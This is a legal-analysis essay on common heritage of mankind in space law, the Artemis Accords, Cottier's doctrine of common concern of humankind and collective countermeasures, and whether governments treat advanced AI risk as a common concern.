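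Under Article 11, the parties undertake only to set up an international regime when exploitation "is about to become feasible". The article does not itself create a body like the International Seabed Authority. The regime's purposes would include orderly development and equitable sharing of benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and for states that had contributed to exploring the Moon.

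| | Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Moon Agreement (1979) |
|---|---|---|
| What the label covers | Exploration and use are the "province of all mankind" | The Moon and its resources are the "common heritage of mankind" |
| Sovereignty | No national appropriation | No national appropriation |
| Ownership of resources | Not mentioned | None while the resources are "in place"; not settled after removal |
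| Sharing of benefits | Use must benefit all countries, but there is no mechanism | Equitable sharing through a future regime |
| Parties on 1 January 2025 | 116 | 17 |

The party counts come from *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), a table by the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). The parties to the Outer Space Treaty include the United States, Russia, China, India and Japan. Iran is a rare example of a state that launches its own satellites but is not a party, having signed the treaty but never ratified it.

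Saudi Arabia is the only state to have left the Moon Agreement. It gave notice on 5 January 2023, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* reports that Saudi Arabia gave no reason. The notice came about six months after it signed the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles that supports the extraction of space resources. Many observers therefore suspect a connection, but other states have stayed in the Moon Agreement after signing the accords.

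### Why the stronger label drew fewer states

The Moon Agreement began as a Soviet initiative, according to NTI's *Moon Agreement*, but the Soviet draft of 1971 did not mention common heritage. Argentina had proposed applying the idea to the Moon's resources a year earlier, and other developing countries took it up. The Soviet Union objected that "heritage" was a term from property and inheritance law and made no sense for places nobody could own. It considered the phrase "province of all mankind" sufficient.

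The UN committee's legal subcommittee worked on the text from 1972 to 1979. The Soviet Union finally accepted a compromise under which common heritage "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement", which made it harder to give the term a broader meaning drawn from the seabed negotiations. The General Assembly then adopted the agreement by consensus, but the Soviet Union never signed it.

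The United States had been more sympathetic to the phrase during the negotiations. Its diplomats maintained that the agreement imposed no moratorium on mining while states waited for a regime. The L5 Society, an American group that campaigned for human settlements in space, still argued that no company would invest in lunar mining if governments could later impose new terms. Critics also expected the future regime to resemble the one then being negotiated for the seabed, in which an international body would control access and redistribute the proceeds. Senators raised similar objections, and the Carter administration did not sign. The International Trade Centre's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon* attributes the absence of both the United States and Russia mainly to the declaration of common heritage.

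Developing countries had asked for the label because they feared that the few states able to reach the Moon would take its resources before anyone else could. Some of them understood common heritage to mean that nobody could mine until a regime existed. Yet most did not join either, probably because the agreement offered them little at the time. It postponed the regime, promised "equitable" rather than equal shares, and gave special consideration to the space powers as well. Once those powers stayed out, there was no prospect of anything to share. The agreement entered into force only in July 1984, after Austria became the fifth country to ratify it, according to SpaceHubs Africa's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*.

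In 2008 seven parties to the agreement, including Austria, Chile, Mexico and the Philippines, tried to make common heritage less off-putting to other states. They argued in a joint statement to the UN committee that the agreement did not rule out commercial exploitation, public or private, as long as it was compatible with common heritage. Few states joined as a result.

The treaties differed in more than the label. The Outer Space Treaty also banned nuclear weapons in orbit, which both superpowers wanted, and its members could stay out of the Moon Agreement without losing any of the Outer Space Treaty's protections. But the Moon Agreement imposed so few immediate duties that they alone can hardly explain states' reluctance to join. States seem to have been reacting to what common heritage might later require. Most industrial states accepted the same label for the seabed after the 1994 revision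 removed the terms they disliked. There were no detailed terms for the Moon, so governments had to judge the label by the seabed regime as it stood around 1980.

### National laws and the Artemis Accords

In 2015 the United States passed a law that entitles its citizens to own, use and sell the resources they obtain in space, subject to the country's international obligations. In the same law, Congress disclaimed any assertion of sovereignty over, or ownership of, a celestial body, much as it had for the seabed in 1980. Luxembourg passed a law on space resources in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. All four countries are parties to the Outer Space Treaty, but none is a party to the Moon Agreement.

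President Trump went further in an April 2020 executive order, declaring that space is a unique domain and that the United States "does not view it as a global commons". He blamed uncertainty about the Moon Agreement for discouraging companies, called the agreement neither effective nor necessary, and noted how few countries had ratified it. He also instructed the Secretary of State to object to any attempt to treat the agreement as customary international law.

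Six months later the United States and seven other countries launched the Artemis Accords. The signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II. The accords are a political commitment, not a treaty. Their ten principles cover subjects from emergency assistance to orbital debris and apply only to governments' civil activities, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords* (2026).

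The Artemis Accords have gained signatories quickly. Portugal became the 60th in January 2026, and there were 76 by late September (Dooren, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*, 2026). Vietnam became the 78th in October, according to MeteoWeb's *Spazio* (2026). China and Russia have not signed.

In 2016 Marboe asked whether the parties to the Moon Agreement would still insist on common heritage after the US statute, or would come to see value in commercial mining. Many have since tried to keep both options open by signing the Artemis Accords. Behind the Black's *Portugal signs Artemis Accords* lists Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Mexico and the Netherlands as signatories, all parties to the Moon Agreement. Peru and Uruguay have also signed, and NASA (2026) announced Türkiye's signature in August. At least ten of the agreement's 17 parties have therefore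 endorsed the accords.

A state can belong to both the Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords without obvious contradiction. The Moon Agreement forbids ownership of resources in place, while the accords concern their extraction. But parties to the Moon Agreement promised to negotiate rules for exploiting these resources once exploitation was about to become feasible, and signing the accords does not release them from that promise. President Trump has instructed NASA to build a base on the Moon (NASA, 2026), which makes it harder to argue that exploitation is still distant.

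### Evidence against custom, or a reading of Article II?

The case that common heritage is customary law is much weaker for space than for the seabed. The Moon Agreement has only 17 parties, which is little evidence of general practice or *opinio juris*. The states best placed to mine have either passed laws contrary to the principle or stayed out of the agreement. The United States would also have a strong case as a persistent objector, given its 2020 executive order, but it hardly needs that argument if no rule has formed.

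The same practice supports the widespread view that the ban on national appropriation is custom, which would bind even a state outside the treaty, such as Iran. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice explained that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions or justifications within that rule. Governments that license space mining do something similar when they insist that they claim no territory and are complying with Article II.

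Governments that support mining present the accords as an interpretation of Article II. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice can guide how a treaty is interpreted if it establishes that the parties agree on its meaning. Not every party has to take part, and silence may count as acceptance if the circumstances call for a response. But 78 signatures do not establish agreement while major parties remain opposed. Russia criticised the US statute, and in 2020 a senior official of its space agency compared the executive order to colonial conquest. The accords are respectable evidence for one reading of the treaty, but they do not bind the other parties to it.

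The United States and the Soviet Union both treated the lunar material they brought back to Earth as their own, and a few Soviet fragments were sold at auction in New York in 1993. Other states did not protest seriously. This practice is a poor guide to commercial mining, because the quantities were small and collected mainly for science. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small samples of lunar soil from companies, partly to set a precedent for commercial sales. One of those companies, the Japanese firm ispace, lost its landers in crashes in 2023 and 2025 before it could complete a sale.

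The word "inherently" in the accords leaves open when extraction might become appropriation. Suppose a US company mines ice in a small crater near the Moon's south pole, and the United States announces a safety zone around the machinery. On the accords' reading, the company owns the ice it extracts, but nobody owns the crater. If the zone kept everyone else out for twenty years, another party to the Outer Space Treaty could reasonably argue that the United States had appropriated the crater by occupation. That party could also request consultations about harmful interference under Article IX of the treaty. It could not demand a share of the profits under the Moon Agreement, because the United States never joined that agreement.

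The answer would differ slightly for a Dutch company. The Netherlands is a party to the Moon Agreement, so it could not recognise the company as the owner of ice still in the ground, and it would have to work towards an international regime. But the agreement sets no royalty for the company to pay. Common heritage would mainly oblige the Netherlands to negotiate, and the agreement places no such duty on the states whose participation would make a regime worthwhile.

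### The UN working group in 2026

A working group of the UN space committee, which includes states on both sides of this dispute, is now trying to agree on principles for space resources. The preamble to *Updated Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities*, by the group's leaders, Freeland and Ahmed (2025), begins with the "common interest of all humankind" in the progress of space exploration, which is close to the wording of the Outer Space Treaty's preamble. Another version, UNOOSA's *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities*, adds a paragraph that calls space the "province of all humankind", but in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on.

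The most important disputed wording concerns Article II. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), a submission from an observer organisation, discusses a possible principle that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation. The phrase closely follows the Artemis Accords. In the October 2025 draft, the principle was among the proposals on which the group had not reached a common understanding.

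The group met during the legal subcommittee's session in April 2026 and went through the draft from the preamble to the definitions and principles. According to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, the group's leaders were to circulate a consolidated draft by early September. The group agreed to hold up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, and aims for consensus by 2027.

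Consensus will be difficult because the committee is divided even over less technical wording. The Secure World Foundation reports that in February 2026 the United States rejected the term "developing countries" in favour of "countries in special situations", and that China and several others resisted the change. The dispute is also relevant to space resources, because any principle on sharing benefits has to identify who should receive them.

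The principles will be recommendations, so they cannot bind a state by themselves. They could still affect the interpretation of Article II. If China and Russia accepted the sentence on extraction, their acceptance would be much better evidence of agreement among the treaty's parties than the accords are, and the case against national mining laws would become very weak. If the group drops the sentence, the United States and its partners can keep their interpretation but will find it harder to claim that the other parties share it.

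## Should common concern bind states by itself?

No court has yet found that common concern or common heritage, without the support of a customary rule, binds a state that is not party to the relevant treaty. Thomas Cottier, a Swiss scholar of trade law, proposes that once states recognise a problem as a common concern of humankind, all of them should have legal duties to deal with it, including a duty to put pressure on governments that do nothing.

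### Cottier's threshold and three duties

From 2015 Cottier led a four-year research project in which doctoral students tested the idea on different problems. Two of those students, Ahmad and Bogdanova (2025), explain the resulting doctrine in *Sovereignty Strikes Back*. A common concern begins with a real problem that crosses borders and that two or more states can solve or prevent only together. A polluted lake between two countries would meet that condition, so for a common concern of *humankind* Cottier also requires that the problem be likely to harm global peace, stability and welfare. Earlier scholars referred to fundamental problems or universal values, terms that Ahmad and Bogdanova consider too vague to define the category's limits. They would assess a new problem by comparing its gravity, urgency and need for joint action with those of the concerns that states already recognise.

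Cottier's chapter *The Principle of Common Concern of Humankind* (2021) sets out three duties for any problem that passes the threshold. States must consult and cooperate more than general international law now requires. They must carry out their international commitments and act at home, if necessary through laws that also have effects abroad. They must also take proportionate countermeasures against free-riders, states that benefit from others' efforts without contributing.

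The duty to cooperate would let a state demand cooperation in fields where no treaty or custom now requires it. Cottier wants states to consult openly and in good faith to set up institutions that can solve the problem. Ahmad and Bogdanova apply this to a human rights crisis. A government that lacks the means to protect its people would have to share accurate information and ask for help, and other states would have to respond in good faith. A government that abuses its people deliberately would have to cooperate with states willing to investigate. If it refused, they could resort to coercion.

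Cottier calls the duty to act at home "homework". It depends on a state's resources and can include measures that no treaty requires. The duty to take countermeasures is the most radical, since it would turn what is at best a right into an obligation. Cottier considers a right insufficient because governments use it only when it suits their own politics and economic interests. A state taking countermeasures would have to give notice, act openly, show that its measure was necessary and proportionate, and accept review by a court.

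Cottier had earlier been less sure about this last duty. In *The Principle of Common Concern and Climate Change*, Cottier, Aerni and colleagues (2014) argued that common concern would authorise a state to act against harmful conduct abroad, but left open how far it would oblige the state to do so. They accepted that common concern did not yet imply any specific obligation beyond a general duty to cooperate. The 2021 chapter also describes a "future principle", which Cottier expects to emerge through "claims and responses". A state claims that a problem is a common concern and acts on that claim, and other states accept or protest. The law of the continental shelf developed in much the same way. President Truman claimed the resources of the US shelf in 1945, and so many governments copied him that the claim soon became a general right.

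According to Ahmad and Bogdanova, Cottier also maintains that the doctrine respects consent because it does not compel any state to subscribe to it. That claim is hard to reconcile with a duty to take countermeasures against states that will not contribute. The two positions are consistent only if the principle first becomes customary law. Persistent objectors would then be exempt, so the doctrine would not bind the most determined hold-outs. If the label instead bound every state as soon as enough others applied it, Cottier's assurance about consent would mean very little.

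The students' case studies covered monetary stability, economic inequality, sanctions over human rights, migration, plastic pollution of the seas and the spread of low-carbon technology. *The Principle of Common Concern of Humankind* lists food security, cyberspace, information technology and big data among the fields that the project did not study. The length of this list suggests that the threshold may exclude very little unless states are strict about what they recognise, since most serious economic problems threaten stability and welfare somewhere.

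### A carbon border charge

Suppose that Belmora, an imaginary state from the earlier examples, charges its steelmakers $80 per tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Its neighbour Arvenia charges nothing and has refused every invitation to discuss emissions. Making a tonne of Arvenian steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, so Belmora charges importers $160 per tonne of steel, the same as a local producer of equally dirty steel would pay. If Arvenia later introduced a carbon price of $30, Belmora would reduce the import charge to $100. The European Union began applying this kind of charge to steel, cement, aluminium and some other imports in January 2026, though it presents the charge as a way to stop production from moving to countries with weaker climate rules, not as a penalty.

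Under Cottier's doctrine, Belmora would first have to seek talks with Arvenia. The charge would count as homework with an effect abroad, because it extends Belmora's own climate policy to goods sold in its market. Cottier and colleagues would go further and oblige members of the World Trade Organization to use their trade rights against polluting production methods. They also mention gentler measures, such as consumer labels and lower tariffs on goods that help solve the problem.

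Cottier and colleagues are clear that common concern does not override existing treaties, so Belmora would still have to comply with its trade agreements. Under the rules of the World Trade Organization, a member may not treat imports from one member worse than the same goods from another, or treat imports worse than domestic products. Arvenia could argue that steel is the same product however it is made, and that a charge that varies with foreign emissions and foreign carbon prices breaks both rules. Belmora would then probably need one of the general exceptions, most likely the one for conserving exhaustible natural resources.

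The dispute over shrimp and sea turtles is the best guide to how that exception works. The United States lost in 1998 partly because it had expected other governments to adopt essentially the same rules as its own, and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with those that complained. It then agreed to accept other methods that were comparably effective, and opened talks with the countries it had neglected. When Malaysia challenged the import ban again, the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001, although the talks had not yet produced an agreement. Belmora should therefore negotiate in good faith and give Arvenia credit for any policy that cuts emissions as effectively as a carbon price. But Arvenia cannot block the charge by refusing to agree.

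In the shrimp case, the Appellate Body avoided deciding whether a state may use the exception to protect resources with no connection to its own territory, because the turtles also swam in US waters. Cottier and colleagues would not require such a connection. They contrast common concern with antitrust law, under which a state may act against foreign companies only if their conduct affects its own markets. Under common concern, a state could act if the conduct harmed the shared objective. This would change little for carbon dioxide, since emissions in Arvenia warm Belmora too. It would matter more if Belmora wanted to tax timber from a distant forest to save species found nowhere else.

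| What Belmora does | Position under trade law | What common concern could add |
|---|---|---|
| Charges $160 a tonne, less credit for Arvenia's own climate policies | Defensible if Belmora treats similar countries alike and tries to negotiate | Support for the conservation exception, and a duty to use it |
| Charges $160 a tonne even after Arvenia adopts an equally effective policy | Probably unlawful, as the US scheme was in 1998 | Nothing, since the charge is no longer necessary |
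| Puts a 25% tariff on all Arvenian goods until Arvenia negotiates | Very likely unlawful | An argument for treating the tariff as a countermeasure |

The tariff in the last row has no link to the emissions of the goods it affects, so the conservation exception probably would not cover it. Belmora would also struggle to argue that it was enforcing other parts of international law. In a 2006 dispute over soft drinks, Mexico defended a tax as a way to make the United States honour the North American trade agreement, and the Appellate Body held that the exception Mexico relied on did not cover such pressure. Belmora might try the security exception, which allows measures in an "emergency in international relations". Ahmad and Bogdanova think this exception leaves states almost complete freedom, with no requirement that measures be proportionate, and that the main use of common concern here would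 be to limit such sanctions.

Critics will say that charges like Belmora's are disguised protectionism. Cottier and colleagues admit that common concern will be used this way, but reply that trade lawyers routinely separate honest measures from protectionist ones and that the dispute settlement system can handle it. That reply was stronger in 2014, before the Appellate Body stopped working. The United States had blocked the appointment of new members, and since December 2019 a losing government has often been able to prevent a final ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

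Unilateral measures have sometimes led to negotiations. In 2012 the EU extended its emissions trading system to all flights to and from its airports. China, India, the United States and others protested, and the EU suspended the scheme for long-distance flights. In 2016 governments agreed on a global scheme at the International Civil Aviation Organization. Cottier and colleagues consider the episode a success because an unpopular measure led governments to negotiate. But the EU's highest court had upheld the measure because the aircraft used EU airports, so the EU did not need common concern to justify it. The global scheme, which mainly makes airlines offset growth in their emissions, is also weaker than the one the EU had tried to impose.

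### Countermeasures by states that are not injured

Belmora can justify the 25% tariff as a countermeasure only if Arvenia has broken a legal duty. Refusing to set a carbon price is not a breach by itself. A complete refusal to regulate emissions or to cooperate with anyone might be a breach, given the customary duties that the International Court of Justice described in 2025. Belmora would also need to show that it was entitled to respond, which is difficult if it cannot prove its own injury.

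The main rules on countermeasures are in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. An *injured* state may take countermeasures, but only to make the other state comply, not to punish it. It must first call on that state to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. The measures may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. They must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and end when the breach ends.

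A state that has not suffered injury has a weaker position. If Arvenia owes the duty *erga omnes*, Belmora could demand under Article 48 that it stop. Article 54 leaves open such a state's right to take "lawful measures" to end the breach and secure reparation for the victims. The Commission chose these words because governments disagreed about whether the measures include countermeasures. In 2000 it had provisionally adopted a text that would have allowed countermeasures for serious breaches. Several governments objected, and the Commission replaced the text with one that leaves the question to later practice. In its commentary, it explained that existing practice was sparse and came from a limited number of states.

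An uninjured state may take unfriendly measures that break no rule, such as cancelling voluntary aid or refusing visas. The dispute is about whether it may also take measures that would otherwise be unlawful. Supporters of such collective countermeasures can point to cases such as the European ban on flights by Yugoslav airlines in 1998, during the repression in Kosovo. Britain applied that ban although its aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice. In 2022 the United States, the EU, Japan and others froze the reserves of the Russian central bank after the invasion of Ukraine. Supporters also ask who else could respond when a government mistreats its own people, since no other state may be injured.

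Opponents reply that governments rarely described these measures as countermeasures, and that some lawyers think the freeze on Russian reserves broke no rule and so needed no such justification. Developing countries have also voted for many years for General Assembly resolutions condemning unilateral economic coercion, so it is hard to claim that states generally accept the practice as lawful. Ahmad and Bogdanova call the legality of such countermeasures debatable, although their doctrine depends on them. They describe their framework for human rights sanctions as a proposal for what the law should be.

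Collective countermeasures are also hard to keep proportionate. Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, which gives little guidance to a state that has suffered none. If forty states each put a tariff on Arvenian goods, the combined effect could ruin the country even if no single tariff looked excessive. The Commission's draft of 2000 would have required states acting together to cooperate, but the Commission dropped that requirement with the rest of the text.

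If Urs is right that certain failures to protect the atmosphere injure every state, however, Belmora could take ordinary countermeasures and would not need Article 54. Trade law might still prevent it from restricting trade because, as Ahmad and Bogdanova point out, the agreements of the World Trade Organization set aside the general rules on state responsibility. Belmora would probably have to choose a countermeasure outside trade, such as suspending an agreement on fishing or air travel.

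Environmental treaties generally avoid sanctions of this kind. Their compliance committees question governments that fall behind and often offer help, which suits a state that wants to comply but lacks the means. This approach does nothing about a government that has left the treaty, the case Cottier's third duty is meant to cover.

### Arguments for lawmaking without consent

Several other scholars doubt that consent should matter as much as it does, though not all draw the same conclusion. Guzman (2012) makes the most direct attack in *Against Consent*. If any state can refuse a new rule, he argues, states can adopt only changes that benefit every state affected. Suppose a limit on fishing would help ninety-nine countries a great deal and harm the hundredth slightly. The hundredth can refuse to join and go on fishing. The others can offer it money or concessions, but that gives more countries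 a reason to hold out for payment. International law therefore favours the status quo, even when most states would be much better off with a change.

Guzman also questions the usual defence of requiring consent, that states are more likely to obey rules they have accepted. A rule that people must breathe in oxygen would have perfect compliance but benefit nobody. Soldiers break the prohibition of war crimes in almost every war, but it is still worth having if they commit fewer crimes because of it. Consent also does not guarantee compliance. Many developing countries accepted the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property because membership required it, and compliance has been a problem ever since.

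Guzman's remedy is more modest than his title suggests. He wants states to give more weight to the non-binding norms (soft law) that international courts and organisations produce without each state's consent, and to expect more compliance with them. That would strengthen an advisory opinion or guidelines against a state that rejected them. It would not turn a phrase in a preamble into a binding duty, nor would it support Cottier's obligatory countermeasures.

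In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) asked whether the shift that writers such as Guzman recommend was taking place in antitrust law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. All three involve global public goods, benefits that nobody can be prevented from enjoying, so each state is tempted to leave others to provide them. Krisch found that international law still rested largely on consent, but that governments were increasingly bypassing it through informal bodies and unilateral action, in which consent mattered less and some states clearly ranked above others. In antitrust, for instance, US courts have since 1945 applied US law to foreign conduct that affects the US market, which gives the US government less need of a treaty.

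This finding can support either side. If the practical alternative to consent is rule by the strongest economies, a common rule that binds everyone may protect weak states better than a formal right to refuse. But Cottier's doctrine relies on the same kind of unilateral action and might make it seem more respectable. Krisch has some sympathy for the case for binding rules without consent but considers it one-sided, because it leaves out arguments about the level at which people should make decisions. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, draw attention to his warning about hierarchy.

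In his 2013 article *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Eyal Benvenisti argued that governments hold their powers partly on behalf of everyone their decisions affect. A national parliament may take decisions that flood or impoverish people abroad who cannot vote in its elections. Benvenisti concluded that, even without a treaty, a government should consider these people's interests, give them a chance to be heard and explain its decision. It may still put its own citizens first in most cases.

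If the United States planned to open a large oil field after leaving the climate treaties, it would, as a trustee in this sense, invite comments from low-lying countries such as Kiribati and answer them, but it would not have to abandon the project just because Kiribati objected. *Paradise Lost*, which also discusses Kiribati, makes the related but more demanding argument that the Framework Convention on Climate Change reflects norms of mandatory cooperation. Benvenisti's theory fits Cottier's first duty well and partly supports the second. It supports the third less, because being a trustee for one's own decisions does not include a mandate to punish other trustees.

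### Objections to a binding principle

The term "common concern" is vague, which is a serious defect in a rule that others may enforce. The International Law Commission had similar doubts about its legal consequences. A government can recognise that migration is a common concern without knowing whether it should admit more people, give more aid or guard its border more closely. Cottier answers that a principle need only give broad guidance and that more specific rules can develop in each field. Courts already apply open standards such as good faith and due diligence, so vagueness alone does not disqualify a rule. But those standards usually qualify a duty that already has some content. In climate law that content comes mainly from treaties and the customary duty of prevention, while in a field such as migration a court has much less to use.

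Another objection is that no accountable body speaks for humankind. A government that claims to act for it answers at most to its own voters. Starrenburg also reports the argument that talk of common interests excludes those who do not share the standards behind them. Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, defends a continuing role for consent among states that disagree. Supporters of the doctrine can reply that states already act as trustees for interests wider than their own, and that Cottier would subject their countermeasures to judicial review. But unless both sides have accepted a court's jurisdiction, no judge will review the measure, and the state that imposed it will decide for itself whether it was proportionate.

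Powerful states would then have the most influence over which problems count and who deserves punishment. Belmora can hurt Arvenia because Arvenian companies need its customers. Vanuatu could not use a tariff to change US climate policy, however strong its legal case. Ahmad and Bogdanova acknowledge a version of this problem with low-carbon technology, since the large economies that could punish states for withholding it are also its main sources and would have to punish themselves.

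Cottier replies that powerful states already use their economic strength for their own purposes, and that a legal principle would at least impose conditions on them. He also wrote in 2012 that the tensions created by unilateral pressure should lead towards "commonly agreed rules" (*The Emerging Principle of Common Concern*), and Cottier and colleagues describe how unilateral action, or the threat of it, helped to build the world trade system. But the same process produced the agreement on intellectual property, to which developing countries consented under pressure, though many would have preferred to do without it. If a doctrine encourages states to press others into agreement, those others may still formally consent but lose much of the protection that consent is meant to give them.

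*Responsibility to Protect (R2P) and the Emerging Principle of Common Concern* (Nadakavukaren Schefer and Cottier, 2012) links common concern to the idea that states may have to protect people from mass atrocities in other countries. Cottier and colleagues present the 2011 intervention in Libya as the first application of that idea. They accept that critics will complain of selective action, but reply that failing to save lives in one country is no reason to let people die in another. Libya gives little support to a principle that binds states without their consent, however, because the UN Security Council had authorised the use of force, and states accept the Council's powers when they join the UN. Russia and China later accused NATO of using a civilian-protection mandate to overthrow the government, which made agreement on Syria harder to reach.

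Developing countries have another reason for caution, because they could acquire duties they had little say in, for problems they did little to cause. Ahmad and Bogdanova cite a UN estimate that the United States and the EU produced about a third of global emissions between 1850 and 2021, while the least developed countries produced about 4%. The doctrine partly accounts for this. A state's homework depends on its capacity, and Cottier relies on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which richer countries and larger polluters do more.

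But Cottier and colleagues also think historical emissions are a poor basis for future duties, because emerging economies now emit so much. They propose "graduation", a scale on which obligations rise with a country's competitiveness, whatever it emitted in the past. That is sensible as climate policy, but a government that industrialised late may see it as a way for older polluters to avoid responsibility for their past emissions. If Arvenia is poor, for example, its steelworkers may lose their jobs because of Belmora's border charge. Ahmad and Bogdanova would combine such charges with transfers of low-carbon technology to reduce the burden on poorer countries. This would answer much of the objection if rich governments made the transfers, but so far these have been inadequate.

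The French international lawyer Prosper Weil made a more general criticism in *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983). He thought two changes were dangerous. Lawyers were beginning to rank some norms above others, through peremptory norms and obligations *erga omnes*, and they were finding customary rules on weaker evidence and applying them to states that had never accepted them. Weil believed that international law had to let states with very different values live together, and that a group of states able to decide which norms were superior and speak for the international community would become an unelected legislature.

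Defenders of common concern can answer the first half of this warning well. Cottier does not place common concern above treaties, and he expects unilateral measures to comply with them. Defenders can also argue that consent never explained all of international law, since new states have generally been bound by existing custom without being asked. The second half is harder to answer. If enough states could declare the principle applicable to a new problem and take countermeasures against any state that disagreed, the result would be very close to what Weil feared. Cottier avoids this only by waiting for custom to form and exempting persistent objectors, so on his account common concern does not bind states by itself.

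### Sovereignty's return

The 2025 essay is partly Ahmad and Bogdanova's reassessment of the project, which they had both worked on. They admit that world affairs have moved in the opposite direction to the one they had hoped for. They describe populist governments that treat trade as a matter of national security, a weaker World Trade Organization and Security Council, and industrial policies that protect domestic firms in the name of the climate. They also draw on Tom Ginsburg's work on "authoritarian international law", which describes how authoritarian governments use international institutions to defend an absolute view of sovereignty. They say the freedom the Paris Agreement leaves to governments has contributed to a collective failure to meet its temperature goals.

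They nevertheless find signs of progress in the phrase's return to the atmosphere guidelines and its repetition by states in the 2022 global biodiversity framework. The rules on carbon markets also oblige parties to the Paris Agreement, but not other states, to report how their joint projects reflect the preamble paragraph that contains the common concern clause. But during the negotiations on the high seas biodiversity agreement, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, an environmental organisation, tried and failed to have common concern included as a general principle. In human rights law, no state or court has yet explicitly endorsed the doctrine.

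Ahmad and Bogdanova conclude from this mixed record that the doctrine is more relevant than ever. They rely on political scientists such as Antje Wiener, who sees dispute as a normal part of how a norm develops, and Wayne Sandholtz, who argues that rejection by some states does not end a norm. Both points are reasonable, but they do not show that common concern is becoming law. If governments openly reject a duty, that counts as practice against a customary rule. If acceptance and rejection are both treated as steps towards recognition, there is no way to tell when a norm has failed.

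The essay's practical advice is more cautious than the doctrine. Ahmad and Bogdanova want governments to write common concern into domestic law and courts to use it in climate cases. They also want to bring it into related legal regimes, above all trade law. They expect unilateral climate measures to multiply, and warn that states must not use common concern as an excuse for protectionism. To prevent this, they insist on prior cooperation, good faith, proportionality and fair treatment of poorer countries. A state could follow all this advice without claiming that common concern binds states that have not agreed to it.

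## Is advanced AI risk a common concern of humankind?

None of the main texts that governments have adopted on artificial intelligence calls its risks a common concern of humankind. The nearest wording is in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern". Since then, governments have agreed more readily on spreading the benefits of AI than on controlling its dangers.

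### What governments have adopted

The Bletchley summit dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The participants recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with their praise of AI's "enormous global opportunities". They also called many of the risks inherently international, which is most of what a common concern clause would assert. But they did not claim to speak for humankind, and they expected national policies to differ. The Bletchley Declaration is a political statement and creates no legal duties, even for its signatories.

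Later summits moved away from AI risk. Chesterman (2026) recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect* that the 2025 meeting replaced "AI safety" with "AI action", and that many attendees thought it resembled a trade show. The United States and Britain did not sign the final 2025 statement.

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, without a vote. The resolution treats the risks of AI, such as discrimination, accidents and threats from malicious actors, mainly as obstacles to sustainable development. It stresses the urgency of a global consensus on safe systems, but encourages each country to follow its own "distinct national" approach to regulation. It refers to "shared global challenges", but as problems that AI could help to solve.

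In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The Irish Times' *A global pact to keep AI in check* (2024) quotes the compact's commitment to "enhance the international governance" of AI "for the benefit of humanity". Russia had proposed an amendment to the pact to stop the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The General Assembly declined to consider the amendment, by 143 votes to 7 with 15 abstentions, and then adopted the pact without a vote. Russia's objection was not specific to AI, but Russia was making the same argument about domestic affairs that a common concern clause is meant to weaken.

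The compact led the Assembly to set up two new bodies in August 2025, again without a vote. They are a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) likewise describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. The panel can warn that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, as it did in July according to the United Nations (2026), but governments would have to decide how to classify the problem legally.

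In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had already gone further than the member states. It described AI as "transboundary in structure and application", expected the technology's harmful side effects to be global too, and concluded that AI needed a global approach. This comes close to the reasoning behind common concern, but the body's members served in a personal capacity, so their view is not evidence of what states believe the law to be. They also found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Bletchley was one of the seven, so the "shared concern" expressed there came from a fairly small group.

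Neither of these resolutions contained the phrase "common concern of humankind", so governments did not have to accept or reject it. That could change in 2027. The second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May, and its co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Agreement that catastrophic risk is a priority would be weaker than a common concern clause, but supporters of such a clause could build on it.

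### Where governments stand now

The United States introduced the March 2024 resolution, and its representative spoke of AI's many existential challenges, according to the UN summary of the meeting. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

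These are objections to the UN as an institution. A government could consistently believe that AI risk concerns everyone and that the UN is the wrong place to deal with it. The US statements are therefore poor evidence that the United States regards the risk as a purely domestic matter, though they suggest it is unlikely to welcome a label written by the General Assembly.

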